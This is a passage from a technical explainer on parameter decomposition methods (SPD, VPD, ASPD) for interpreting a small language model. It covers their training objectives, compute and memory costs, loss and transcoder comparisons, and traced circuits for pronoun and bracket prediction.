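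The problem is most serious for the value and output matrices. Two positions can hold identical values while a later token attends to only one of them, so whether the subcomponents that produced a value were necessary depends on the rest of the sequence. Some models add position information to the activations from the start, which makes the two "bank" tokens slightly different. The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed adds it only after applying the query and key matrices, so the inputs at the two positions are the same in the first layer.

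The attention layer that Christensen and Smith added solves this. It sits in front of the individual networks and has a single head and no MLP. At each position n, it gathers information from the rest of the sequence and joins it to the original activation xₙ:

```
x̄ₙ  =  [ softmax( (qₙKᵀ + rₙ) / √d ) V ,  xₙ ]
g   =  σ( γ_c(x̄ₙ) )
```

The first line is ordinary attention, in which the softmax turns the products of the query qₙ and the keys K into weights that sum to 1. The extra term rₙ depends on the distance between positions, d is the length of a key, and the values also contain their absolute positions. In the second line, γ_c is the small network for subcomponent c, and σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. This addition allows the two occurrences of "bank" to get different causal importances, but it slows each training step, particularly on long sequences.

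VPD replaces these small networks with a single transformer for the whole model. At each token, the transformer takes the activations entering all 24 matrices, rescales them to comparable sizes and joins them into a list of 27,648 numbers. It then outputs all 38,912 causal importances at once. It has eight layers, twice as many as the language model, and its residual stream of 2,048 numbers is more than twice as wide.

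Because this network takes input from every layer, it can use information about what happens later in the model. A subcomponent in the first layer may respond strongly to a token and still be unneeded because a later layer suppresses its effect. The network also attends in both directions, whereas the language model lets each token attend only to earlier ones. The causal importance of a subcomponent at the first "bank" can depend on the words that follow, which the language model cannot use when it processes that token.

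The final step limits the values to between 0 and 1. If the network outputs −2 for a subcomponent, the limit turns this into 0, and a small change to the −2 makes no difference, so ordinary training would have no way to make the subcomponent active again. SPD avoided this by multiplying values below 0 by 0.01 instead of setting them to 0, but the resulting slightly negative masks made training unstable. VPD uses a mask of exactly 0 and passes back a weak training signal as if values below 0 were still being scaled down, but only when the signal would raise the value.

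Bushnaq and colleagues report that most of the unwanted splitting seen in toy models under a strong importance penalty disappears with the new rule, so the splitting was largely a side effect of the negative masks.

### Masking only some of the matrices

In SPD, combining full masks with masks on one matrix at a time worked better than using either alone, because it covered more varied ablations. But masking one matrix at a time takes a separate run for each matrix, which adds 24 runs per step for the language model.

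VPD gets the same variety from a single run. At each token, training picks a random number from 1 to 24, chooses that many matrices at random, and masks only those, while the others keep their original weights. Both the stochastic and the adversarial terms use this scheme.

Christensen and Smith had introduced similar partial tests for another reason. Their GPT-2 trial used only two sentences, one of which was "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". With so little text, training can find a decomposition that gives the right answer without using the model's own mechanism. A few new subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" straight to the output, and every other causal importance could fall to 0. Christensen and Smith often saw a milder version, in which the last layer kept too many active subcomponents so that the other layers could have very few.

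Masking a random subset of layers makes this much harder. In some runs the last layer has its original weights, so the earlier layers have to supply what it normally relies on. In others, the new pieces have to work with original layers they don't fit. Christensen and Smith gave the partial tests a coefficient of 10 and the corresponding full tests 0.1. Pieces that always write "golf" are less of a danger with a large dataset, because they would cause large errors on other texts.

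### The published recipe

Bushnaq and colleagues give advice for applying VPD to other models. They usually leave the coefficients of the adversarial and stochastic terms at 0.5 and adjust the three penalties relative to them:

| Coefficient | Their value | If it is too low | If it is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.0002 | Too many subcomponents are active at once | The decomposition collapses and the output is poor |
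| Frequency | 0.0001 | There are fewer subcomponents, with several unrelated roles each | Too few are active, unless the importance coefficient is lowered |
| Remainder | 10,000,000 | The subcomponents don't add up to a working model | Little harm, unless it is far too high |

The importance coefficient is among the most sensitive settings. The learning rate (how far each step moves the values) and the adversarial sources' separate learning rate also need a lot of tuning. In this run, the main learning rate started at 0.00005 and fell to a tenth of that, while the rate for the adversarial sources stayed at 0.01 after a short warm-up. The paper suggests starting the frequency coefficient at half the importance coefficient. It also suggests repeatedly multiplying the remainder's coefficient by ten until the unmasked subcomponents reproduce the model's output almost exactly.

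The most important measurements for judging the result are the KL divergence under a fresh adversarial search and L0. L0 should be well below the rank of the original matrices, because otherwise the decomposition hasn't simplified anything.

Christensen and Smith added a third test to the training objective, in which the causal importances themselves serve as the mask, because it gives a less noisy signal than random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues leave it out because they found that training on it makes an almost perfect score on that test trivial to achieve, even if the pieces have captured no more of the model's computation. The causal importance network is large, and if its outputs were the exact mask, it could adjust them on each text until the answer came out right. Random and adversarial masks limit this because a causal importance then sets only the lowest permitted factor. Bushnaq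 and colleagues still monitor the score, which is informative because they don't train on it.

The recipe is based on one four-layer language model and a range of toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger causal importance network, and deeper models to need more search steps with a lower adversarial learning rate. They consider their current search method fairly primitive and think a better one could make decompositions substantially more robust.

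## Memory and compute

APD could not have run on even a small language model, because each of its components takes up as much memory as the whole network. Rank-one subcomponents removed that obstacle. Training accounts for most of the remaining resource use, and most of its computation goes to the causal importance network and the search for damaging masks. The papers give dimensions and settings but few totals, so most of the totals have to be calculated from those figures.

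### Storing the pieces

The 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed contain 28,311,552 weights. A full-size component needs one number per weight, so 38,912 such components would take about 1.1 trillion numbers, or 2.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Fewer components might be enough, since one full-size component can hold a mechanism that spans several subcomponents. But even 1,000 components would take 28 billion numbers, while the model itself has only 67 million weights.

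A rank-one piece of a matrix with d_out rows and d_in columns consists of two lists, so it takes only d_out + d_in numbers. For an MLP matrix, that is 3,840 numbers instead of 2,359,296. Multiplying by the published number of pieces gives the storage for one layer:

| Matrix | Size | Pieces | Numbers per piece | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 768 × 768 | 512 | 1,536 | 786,432 |
| Key | 768 × 768 | 512 | 1,536 | 786,432 |
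| Value | 768 × 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 1,572,864 |
| Output | 768 × 768 | 1,024 | 1,536 | 1,572,864 |
| First MLP matrix | 3,072 × 768 | 3,072 | 3,840 | 11,796,480 |
| Second MLP matrix | 768 × 3,072 | 3,584 | 3,840 | 13,762,560 |
| Whole layer | | 9,728 | | 30,277,632 |

The four layers together need about 121 million numbers, roughly 9,100 times fewer than full-size components would. The remainder doesn't need to be stored, because it can be computed during training from the original matrix and the pieces.

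The decomposition is still 4.3 times as large as the weights it decomposes. Some growth is unavoidable because reproducing a full-rank 768 × 768 matrix exactly takes 768 rank-one pieces, and 384 pieces take up as much space as the matrix, so the storage doubles. Superposition may require more pieces than the rank, which would increase the storage further.

Cao and colleagues used many more pieces for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of the same width. They gave each of its 72 matrices 6,144 pieces, or 442,368 in all. These take about 1.02 billion numbers, 12 times the 84.9 million weights decomposed. The same number of full-size components would take about 38 trillion.

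Including the embedding matrix would take a lot of memory. The matrix has a row for each of 50,277 tokens, so a single rank-one piece takes 51,045 numbers, and one piece per token would take 2.6 billion.

Rank-one pieces also leave some work for later, because they may need to be grouped into components. Bushnaq and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups, based on how often they are active together. Their 9,972 alive subcomponents form about 50 million pairs, which is manageable. If all 442,368 pieces of GPT-2 small were alive, they would form about 98 billion pairs.

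### Wider models

Whether storage becomes a problem again in larger models depends on how many pieces a wider matrix needs. In a square matrix of width d, each piece takes 2d numbers to store. If the number of pieces grows in proportion to d, the total grows as d², as the matrix does, so the decomposition stays a constant multiple of the model's size. If the number of pieces grows as d², the total grows as d³.

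As an example, take a value matrix with 1,024 pieces and make the model ten times wider:

| | Width 768 | Width 7,680, pieces grow as d | Width 7,680, pieces grow as d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the matrix | 590,000 | 59 million | 59 million |
| Number of pieces | 1,024 | 10,240 | 102,400 |
| Numbers stored | 1.57 million | 157 million | 1.57 billion |
| Multiple of the matrix | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27 |

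Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Cao and colleagues set the number of pieces for GPT-2 small at eight times the smaller dimension of each matrix. This follows the pattern that needs less memory and compute, but they chose the number rather than measuring how many mechanisms the matrices contain. The answer could also differ between attention and MLP matrices.

### The size of the causal importance network

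The causal importance network in VPD is much larger than the model it helps to decompose. Its weights, leaving out small terms such as biases, are:

```
input matrix:    27,648 × 2,048                           =   56.6 million
eight layers:    8 × (4 × 2,048²  +  2 × 2,048 × 8,192)   =  402.7 million
output matrix:   2,048 × 38,912                           =   79.7 million
total                                                     =  539.0 million
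```

This network is eight times the size of the whole language model, 19 times the size of the weights being decomposed, and more than four times the size of the stored pieces. It contains 82% of the roughly 660 million numbers that training adjusts.

The separate networks in SPD would need far fewer weights than the shared transformer, because each takes in a single number. With a hidden layer of 64 neurons, each would have about 128 weights, so 38,912 of them would have about 5 million in total. Separate networks that each take in all the activations entering their matrix would need about 4 billion, and the shared transformer falls between these two totals.

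Christensen and Smith chose this larger input for their GPT-2 trial, which used 768 subcomponents per matrix. If each small network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons, the networks for one 768 × 768 matrix would contain about 38 million weights, 64 times as many as the matrix itself.

They also measured the cost of adding attention to the importance networks. These are the training steps per second on their token-copying transformer, with FlexAttention, a tool for generating faster attention code, in the last row:

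| Input to each small network | 16 tokens | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 10,240 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number its subcomponent reads | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| All activations at the position | 13 | 13 | 10 | 11 |
| Activations plus attention | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Activations plus attention, FlexAttention | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The runs with the longest sequences used batches of 4 instead of 64 to fit into memory, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the others. At 1,024 tokens, training with ordinary attention was about five times slower than in the version with activations alone, but FlexAttention recovered much of the lost speed.

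These timings are a poor guide to how much compute attention uses in VPD. The copying transformer is only 16 numbers wide, so comparing every pair of positions is a large part of its work. In VPD's much wider importance network, the same comparisons account for about 3% of a forward pass at 512 tokens. The share would rise to nearly 40% at 10,240 tokens, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the sequence length.

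Deeper models pose a different problem, because this network's residual stream has to hold activations from every layer. In VPD, the network compresses 27,648 numbers into a stream 2,048 wide. GPT-2 small would supply 82,944 numbers, and compressing them by the same factor would require a stream 6,144 wide. An eight-layer network of that width would have about 3.6 billion weights, 43 times as many as GPT-2 small's decomposed matrices, compared with 14 times for the four-layer model.

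When Cao and colleagues trained VPD on the whole of GPT-2 small for comparison, they avoided this growth by keeping the width at 2,048 and the depth at eight layers. With 6,144 outputs for each matrix, such a network has about 1.5 billion weights, most of them in the output matrix. It is smaller because it compresses the activations three times as much, which could make the causal importances less accurate.

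### Memory during training

Training takes more memory than storing the weights alone. Bushnaq and colleagues use Adam, a standard training algorithm that keeps two running averages for every number it adjusts. Each trained number is stored with its gradient and these two averages, making four numbers in all, so training the pieces and the importance network together requires storing about 2.6 billion numbers, or 10.6 gigabytes at four bytes each.

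The adversarial sources take up even more memory. There is one for each subcomponent at each token position in the batch, or about 1.28 billion in total. Adam also adjusts these, and the two averages it keeps for each source bring the total to 3.8 billion numbers, or 15.3 gigabytes. The causal importances for the batch add another 1.28 billion numbers.

This memory grows with the number of subcomponents multiplied by the number of tokens. At the same batch size, the 442,368 subcomponents of GPT-2 small would need 14.5 billion sources, not counting the averages. Splitting the batch over several processors also splits the sources, so they don't all have to fit on one machine. Smaller batches would also reduce memory, but the frequency penalty would then estimate how often each subcomponent is active from fewer tokens.

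### Operations in a training step

Vigouroux and Sharkey publish a rule for estimating the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications a computer performs. Each weight requires two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Attention between positions and the conversion to vocabulary scores require more. A backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, counts as twice as many operations as a forward pass.

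By this rule, a forward pass through the original language model takes 0.14 billion operations per token. A forward pass through the decomposed model takes 0.33 billion, because it replaces 28 million weights with 121 million numbers. A forward and a backward pass through the decomposed model therefore take 0.98 billion together. VPD runs this pair of passes once for the random masks and three times for the adversarial masks. The first two adversarial pairs only improve the sources, and the third also trains the pieces.

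| Part of the step | Billions of operations per token | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, forward only | 0.14 | 2% |
| Causal importance network, forward and backward | 3.33 | 45% |
| Random masks, forward and backward | 0.98 | 13% |
| Adversarial masks, three forward and backward passes | 2.93 | 40% |
| Total | 7.38 | 100% |

These figures are rough. The rule leaves out the multiplication by the remainder, which would raise the total by about 9%, but it counts the full compute of a backward pass even for weights that never change.

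The memory and compute required depend on the total number of subcomponents, not on L0, the number active on a given token. Random and adversarial masks can multiply an unneeded subcomponent by any factor from 0 to 1, so testing whether unneeded subcomponents can be safely removed requires including nearly all of them in the computation.

The published training details for VPD list 400,000 steps but not the hardware or the total number of operations. At 32,768 tokens per step, the run processed 13.1 billion tokens, which comes to about 9.7 × 10^19 operations. Training the language model itself took 52.4 billion tokens and, by the same estimate, about 2.2 × 10^19 operations. Decomposing the model took roughly 4.4 times as much computation as training it, on a quarter as many tokens.

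Vigouroux and Sharkey also give no totals, but they report that one of their targeted decompositions used about 7% of the FLOPs of this run. This matches the rule's estimate for their published settings, which is 6.7 × 10^18 operations, or 7% of the estimate for VPD, assuming three adversarial updates per step.

A processor that sustained 200 trillion operations per second would take between five and six days to complete the full VPD run. With the same proportions and number of tokens, a model with 8 billion decomposed weights would require about 2.7 × 10^22 operations, or about 1,600 days on one such processor. A large laboratory could afford to spread this work over a few hundred processors. But the importance network would need about 150 billion weights at the same proportions. A larger model might also need more training tokens, more adversarial steps or more pieces relative to its size.

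Tuning also takes compute beyond the one successful run, because each attempt requires another run or a good part of one. Vigouroux and Sharkey call scaling the method to large models "costly and risky".

### Fewer masks and cheaper searches

VPD already reduces compute in some ways. Bushnaq and colleagues use one set of random masks per step because using more made little difference to training. They also mask a random selection of matrices, which avoids SPD's 24 separate runs. Those runs would total 10.6 billion operations per token, more than the rest of the step.

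Keeping the adversarial sources between steps saves even more compute. A fresh search with 20 updates on every batch would raise a step from 7.4 billion operations per token to about 24 billion. Cutting VPD's three updates to one would save another 26% of the step's compute, but the search would have less opportunity to adjust as the text and pieces change.

Another option is to start the search later. In their targeted decompositions, Vigouroux and Sharkey switched on the adversarial term only after 20% or 80% of training, depending on the experiment. In the VPD run, starting at 80% would cut the total by about 32%, but it would leave only 80,000 steps to remove cancelling pieces that had formed under random masks alone. Their experiments don't show whether that would be enough for a whole model.

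Vigouroux and Sharkey share their adversarial sources across the sequences in a batch. Doing the same in VPD would reduce the number of sources from 1.28 billion to about 20 million. This would save memory but little computation, because the model would still have to process every sequence. The adversarial search could also no longer adapt to individual texts.

A better starting point might also reduce the number of training steps. guydar hopes that starting from the model's own weights would help, and cites a related experiment on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into features. Initializing the autoencoders with data samples made training about 10% faster. A similar gain here would be modest, and the result may not carry over to weights.

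### Simpler importance networks

The importance network takes nearly half the operations, so shrinking it is an obvious way to reduce compute. Halving its width to 1,024, with its MLPs narrowed to match, would reduce it from 539 million to about 169 million weights and cut the operations in the whole step by about 31%. But the smaller network might predict causal importance less accurately. Predictions that are too low would cause the masks to remove necessary subcomponents and damage the output, while predictions that are too high for unnecessary subcomponents would raise L0. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the present design is already too simple to predict thousands of values at every position, and propose more sophisticated designs as a way to scale up.

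ASPD uses a smaller importance function, an encoder that works on one token at a time. For a matrix of GPT-2 small, a linear encoder from the 768-wide residual stream to 6,144 pieces has about 4.7 million weights, and training needs a decoder of the same size. An encoder and decoder for each of the 72 matrices would total 680 million weights, less than half the estimate for VPD's network. Cao and colleagues reduce this further by having the query, key and value matrices in a layer share one encoder.

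The encoder can use only the information in the residual stream at its own position, not the later layers and tokens that VPD's network uses. Cao and colleagues partly work around this for the attention output matrix by giving its encoder the residual stream after attention, which includes the information that attention has moved to that position. Their encoder also switches each piece fully on or off, so it gives no intermediate causal importances.

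### One matrix at a time

Training the matrices separately reduces peak memory. The largest set of pieces for a single matrix in VPD contains 13.8 million numbers, compared with 121 million for all 24 matrices. The importance network can also be smaller. When Cao and colleagues applied VPD to one MLP matrix of GPT-2 small, their importance network had four layers, a width of 512 and about 26 million weights. The 24,576 pieces contained another 94 million numbers, 40 times as many as the matrix they decomposed.

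Training the matrices separately doesn't necessarily reduce computation, however. If the aim is still to preserve the model's final predictions, each matrix needs its own passes through the whole model. One random and three adversarial passes for each of the 24 matrices would take about 43 billion operations per token, compared with 3.9 billion when VPD trains them together. A local objective such as ASPD's avoids these passes by comparing the pieces directly with the output of their own matrix, which doesn't require running the later layers.

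Neither form of separate training tests how the pieces work together. Two matrices may each pass their own test with small errors that add up to a large one when both use only their necessary pieces. A contribution from one matrix may cancel a contribution from another, which an ablation test can detect only if it masks both at once. A local objective also treats every error in a matrix's output alike, whether it changes the prediction or has no effect on later layers.

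## Results on a 67-million-parameter language model

Bushnaq and colleagues first trained the language model themselves on part of the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. They then decomposed it. The model has 67 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, and it does well on relatively few tasks, all of them simple, such as closing a bracket.

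The same team designed the method, tuned its settings throughout the project, and trained the transcoders they compared it with. This one success shows that the method can work on a whole language model, but it gives little evidence of how much tuning another team would need or how well the method would work on a model trained by other people. The team also decomposed a smaller, two-layer model that they had trained on simple stories. Its subcomponents and circuits were cleaner, but it handles a much narrower range of text.

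### How many subcomponents the model uses

On average, 205 of the 9,972 alive subcomponents were active at each token, or 2.1%. The layers, which researchers number from 0, differ a good deal:

| Layer | Subcomponents available | Alive | Active per token | Active as a share of alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
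| 3 | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| Total | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

An L0 of 205 averages between eight and nine subcomponents per matrix, and each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. The 205 subcomponents contain at most 0.8 million numbers, compared with 28.3 million weights in the 24 matrices. By this count, the description of what the model does at a single token is short, though a description of a whole text would be longer because different tokens use different subcomponents.

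These counts also depend on the importance penalty, so they don't directly measure how many mechanisms each layer has.

### Loss under different masks

A low L0 is of little use if the model's predictions get much worse when only the active subcomponents are left. The usual measure of prediction quality is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. The original model has a loss of 2.71 on held-out text, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 6.7% for the correct token.

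Bushnaq and colleagues measured the loss with the remainder left out and various masks on the subcomponents:

| What stays in the model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original weights | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
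| Only those with a causal importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Each subcomponent multiplied by its causal importance | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

Leaving out the remainder raises the loss by only 0.01, so the subcomponents add up to almost the same model. Removing the subcomponents with a causal importance of 0 raises it more, from 2.72 to 2.94. Random masks, which keep about half of each of these subcomponents on average, give a loss of 2.84. Taken together, these subcomponents therefore still help the predictions a little, although by the strict rule removing them should change nothing.

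Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.01 to the loss, so subcomponents with very low causal importance contribute little. Text generated under the different masks also looked much like the original model's in most cases. However, a long adversarial search can find permitted masks that do far more damage than these.

### Pretraining compute recovered

The last column of the table shows what percentage of its total training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the masked model. A result of 8% means that the masked model predicts text no better than the original did 8% of the way through training.

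The increase in loss from 2.71 to 3.02 is equivalent to losing about the last 92,000 of the model's 100,000 training steps, because language models improve quickly at the start of training and slowly after that. The model had reached 2.84, the loss under random masks, by about step 27,000, so nearly three quarters of the training went into lowering the loss by the last 0.13. Even the increase of 0.01 from leaving out the remainder is equivalent to losing the last 17,600 steps.

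The percentages may be slightly too high. At step 27,000 the learning rate was still at about 85% of its peak, and loss usually drops as the learning rate comes down. A model trained for only 27,000 steps, with the learning rate falling to its minimum by the end, would probably have reached a loss below 2.84. A masked model with a loss of 2.84 would then match a run that used less than 27% of the compute.

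Bushnaq and colleagues found a published figure on this measure for only one other method, a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features. Replacing the activations at a single layer of GPT-4 with the autoencoder's output recovered 10% of the pretraining compute. VPD recovered between 8% and 27% while decomposing every layer, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider a favorable comparison.

The upper figure of 27% means little for this comparison, because random masks leave about half of the unneeded weights in place. A sparse autoencoder passes on only its active features, so the closer equivalent is a model with only the important subcomponents. That model recovers 8% to 12%, about the same as the autoencoder. Doing this for a whole model is harder than for one layer, but GPT-4 is also far larger and more capable, so it has much more performance to lose.

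The researchers also caution that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally close to the most efficient use of compute. Their model saw 52.4 billion tokens, a lot for its size at nearly 800 per weight. When a model has trained for so long that its loss has almost stopped falling, a given increase in loss cancels a larger share of its training. This could make VPD's percentages look worse than the autoencoder's for the same damage. OpenAI has not published the details of GPT-4's training, so outsiders cannot calculate a correction.

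### Comparison with transcoders

The comparison with transcoders is more informative because it uses the same language model for every method. A per-layer transcoder replaces one MLP and uses only the few strongest of a large set of features. Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder also reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of several layers.

The team trained both kinds of transcoder with about 4,000 and about 32,000 features, keeping an average of 8 to 64 active. They then replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. They left the attention matrices out of the comparison because these transcoders don't decompose them.

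Counting active pieces fairly is difficult, because one feature and one subcomponent do different amounts of work. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used three counts:

- The number of active features per transcoder, or active subcomponents per matrix.
- The number used to produce each MLP's output. This doubles VPD's count, roughly, because an MLP has two matrices, and it also charges a cross-layer feature for every layer it writes to.
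- The total number of weights in the active pieces.

The third count matters because features and subcomponents differ in size. A per-layer feature reads from one direction in the residual stream and writes to another, which takes 1,536 numbers to describe. A subcomponent of an MLP matrix takes 3,840, as does a cross-layer feature that writes to all four layers.

VPD did better on all three counts. For the same number of active pieces or weights, it raised the loss by less than either kind of transcoder. But VPD is trained to preserve the model's final predictions, which is close to what the test measures, while transcoders are normally trained to match each MLP's output, without accounting for which errors later layers would ignore. The researchers concede that this difference arguably makes the comparison unfair. VPD was also trained on 13.1 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million,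 although transcoders may need less data.

### The same training goal for both

The team then trained new transcoders to preserve the final predictions, using the same KL divergence as VPD. This raises a question that doesn't come up when each layer trains separately: what should a transcoder in a later layer receive as input? It can get the activations that the earlier transcoders produce, with their errors, or the clean activations from the original model. The researchers trained some transcoders each way and tested them both ways. These are the increases in loss:

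| Trained on | Tested with errors passed on | Tested with clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders: errors passed on | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Transcoders: clean inputs | 2.9 to 3.5 | 0.18 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappears when the training and test conditions match. With clean inputs and 16 active features, for example, the per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD. Passing each layer's errors on to later layers is the more realistic test, because a model made of transcoders would have no clean activations. On that test, the best transcoders and VPD perform about equally well.

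VPD's loss still hardly changes between the tests, while a transcoder can do many times worse in the condition it wasn't trained for. Bushnaq and colleagues explain this difference by compensation. A transcoder that always receives the same errors from earlier layers can learn to correct them, so it no longer only imitates its own MLP. If it only imitated the MLP, it would do better on clean inputs, but it does several times worse. VPD has less opportunity to compensate because its training masks a different random selection of matrices each time and because its subcomponents add up to the original weights.

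A third set of transcoders was trained one at a time, with the rest of the model left intact. They raised the loss by only 0.13 to 0.19 when tested individually, but by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four were used together. Training transcoders separately can therefore prevent them from learning to compensate, but errors then build up from layer to layer.

Masking all 24 matrices to keep only the subcomponents with a causal importance above 0 raised the loss by 0.23, from 2.71 to 2.94. The transcoder tests showed a larger increase, 0.32 to 0.42, which is puzzling because they masked only the MLPs. The two measurements must differ in some other way, so their results are best not compared directly.

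### Agreement between runs

If a model has one true set of mechanisms, repeated decompositions should find the same pieces. The researchers ran VPD five times with different random seeds, matched each direction in one run to the most similar direction in another, and averaged the cosine similarities. They did the same for the transcoders:

| Method | Average similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained to match each MLP | 0.81 |
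| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match each MLP | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions read from | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions written to | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final predictions | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final predictions | 0.35 |
| VPD before training, either direction | 0.13 |

Results from different VPD runs are far more similar than expected by chance, and slightly more similar than those from transcoders with the same training goal, but much less similar than those from ordinary transcoders. The similarity between whole subcomponents was only 0.28, because the directions a subcomponent reads from and writes to must both match. By contrast, SPD's pieces matched the correct ones with a similarity of 1.000 on toy networks with known mechanisms.

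Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much this matters. They suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, all faithful to what it computes. If so, different runs could produce different decompositions without any being wrong. Even then, a list of subcomponents from one run, including those in the circuits below, would be one of several possible descriptions.

### Testing whether the subcomponents make sense

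The team used an intruder test to check whether each subcomponent responds to a recognizable kind of text. A language model judge received several passages on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick out the odd one. This should be easy if the passages that activate the subcomponent have something in common. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

VPD's subcomponents scored much worse on coherence when any causal importance above 0 counted as active than when the threshold was 0.1. At 0.1, their scores were competitive with those of ordinary transcoders and better than those of transcoders trained on the final predictions. Together with the loss measurements, this is a point in VPD's favor, because the ordinary transcoders preserved the predictions less well than VPD, and the other transcoders, which did preserve them, were less coherent.

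The researchers justify the higher threshold by noting that ignoring importances below 0.1 raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. That is a fair reason to think weak activity matters little to the predictions. With this threshold, though, the good scores apply only to each subcomponent's stronger activity, and some of its weaker activity has no clear theme. The test also doesn't show whether the shared theme is what the subcomponent computes. A subcomponent could be active on sentences about women, for instance, and do something there unrelated to gender.

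The team had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, write a label of about eight words for each of the 10,000 most frequently active subcomponents. Each prompt included up to 30 passages and the tokens most associated with the subcomponent. Many labels are specific, such as "opening parentheses, brackets, braces, and quotes". Others are vague, and in one case Gemini found no clear pattern. The researchers also found that some labels missed an important part of what a subcomponent did, so the labels are useful for browsing but are not a reliable account of the model.

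### Tracing the choice of a pronoun

Bushnaq and colleagues traced how the model gets from a text to a prediction for a few short prompts. Knowing when single subcomponents are active doesn't explain this process. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". To do this, it has to predict a pronoun and match its gender to "princess".

Even a simple prompt like this uses hundreds of subcomponents, most of them for other predictions. The researchers therefore trained a new set of causal importances for this prompt alone. They kept the subcomponents fixed and trained the importances only to keep "her" likely after "lost", under random and adversarial masks, with as few important subcomponents as possible. This left 150 important subcomponents.

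They then estimated how strongly each of these subcomponents affects each later one:

```
attribution  =  (∂a_target / ∂a_source)  ×  a_source  ×  g_source
```

Here a is the number that a subcomponent reads from the activations, and g is its causal importance. The first factor is the rate at which the target's reading changes as the source's reading rises. If the source reads 2, its causal importance is 1, and this rate is 0.5, the attribution is 1. The calculation blocks every path through a third subcomponent, so it measures only direct effects.

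Two separate paths contribute most to the prediction of "her". One starts at "princess", where subcomponents in the layer 0 MLP respond to words associated with women. Attention in layer 3 then carries this information to the position of "lost", where an attention output subcomponent raises the score of "her". The other path starts at "lost", where subcomponents in the layer 2 MLP respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely.

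Attributions are only estimates and, like those in APD, they can miss an effect that a small change doesn't reveal. But the researchers also tested the first path directly. When they removed its last subcomponent from the original model, the top prediction changed from "her" to "his", which is good evidence that the subcomponent carries information about gender. Another subcomponent on the same path responds to women's names but also to various unrelated texts, perhaps scientific ones.

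The researchers repeated the search without random or adversarial masks, with every subcomponent outside the selection turned off. This left only six subcomponents, which lie almost exactly on the same two paths. With these six alone, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.895, and it also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess".

These six subcomponents are enough to produce "her" when everything else is off, but they don't suppress the subcomponents that raise the probability of other words, and a search for a damaging mask brings the probability of "her" below 0.0005. With the larger set of 150, the search only lowers it from the original 0.586 to 0.443.

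Neither set explains why the original probability of "her" is 0.586. The larger set gives "her" a probability of 1.000 when only its subcomponents are on, because the objective rewarded a high probability rather than a match to the original. The set therefore leaves out whatever lowered the probability in the original model.

A second prompt, "The prince lost his crown", served as a comparison. The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512, and the search kept 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 from the first prompt, 95 appear again at the same positions. These include the path from the verb but not the one that carries femaleness.

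The search without random or adversarial masks again found six subcomponents. Those that carry information from "prince" respond to both male and female contexts, though more often to male ones. The researchers suspect that the model predicts "his" by default unless something in the text indicates a woman. To test this, they ran the princess prompt with only the six subcomponents from the prince prompt, and the model predicted "his". This result fits their explanation, but these six subcomponents may also be unable to produce "her".

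### Tracing a closing bracket

The other case is a piece of mathematical notation, `< u , v >`. After `v`, the model gives the closing `>` a probability of 0.547, so it must have tracked the bracket opened three tokens earlier. The search kept 158 subcomponents, most of which appear to specialize in closing brackets and similar marks.

Here the researchers removed several groups of subcomponents from the original model and recorded the new probability of `>`:

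| Removed from the original model | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The layer 3 MLP subcomponent with the largest contribution | 0.158 |
| The layer 2 MLP subcomponent with the next largest | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| The layer 1 attention outputs at `v` | 0.015 |
| The layer 2 attention outputs at `v` | 0.02 |
| The layer 3 attention outputs, except one | 0.498 |

Without the two MLP subcomponents, the model instead predicts other marks such as `)`. Without the layer 2 attention outputs, the probability of `)` rises from 0.079 to 0.279, and that of `]` from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still predicts a closing bracket but no longer the right kind, so these subcomponents seem to identify the angle bracket in particular.

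The attributions also suggest how the layers work together. Layer 1 moves some information about the opening bracket to the position of `v`, mainly because attention in that layer routinely goes to recent tokens. That information helps trigger a more specific query in layer 2, which matches an opening mark and retrieves more detail about it. Layer 3 adds little. The exception in the table is one subcomponent that affects nearly everything after it, and removing it ruins the prediction. The researchers think it sets the general size of the activations and is not specific to brackets.

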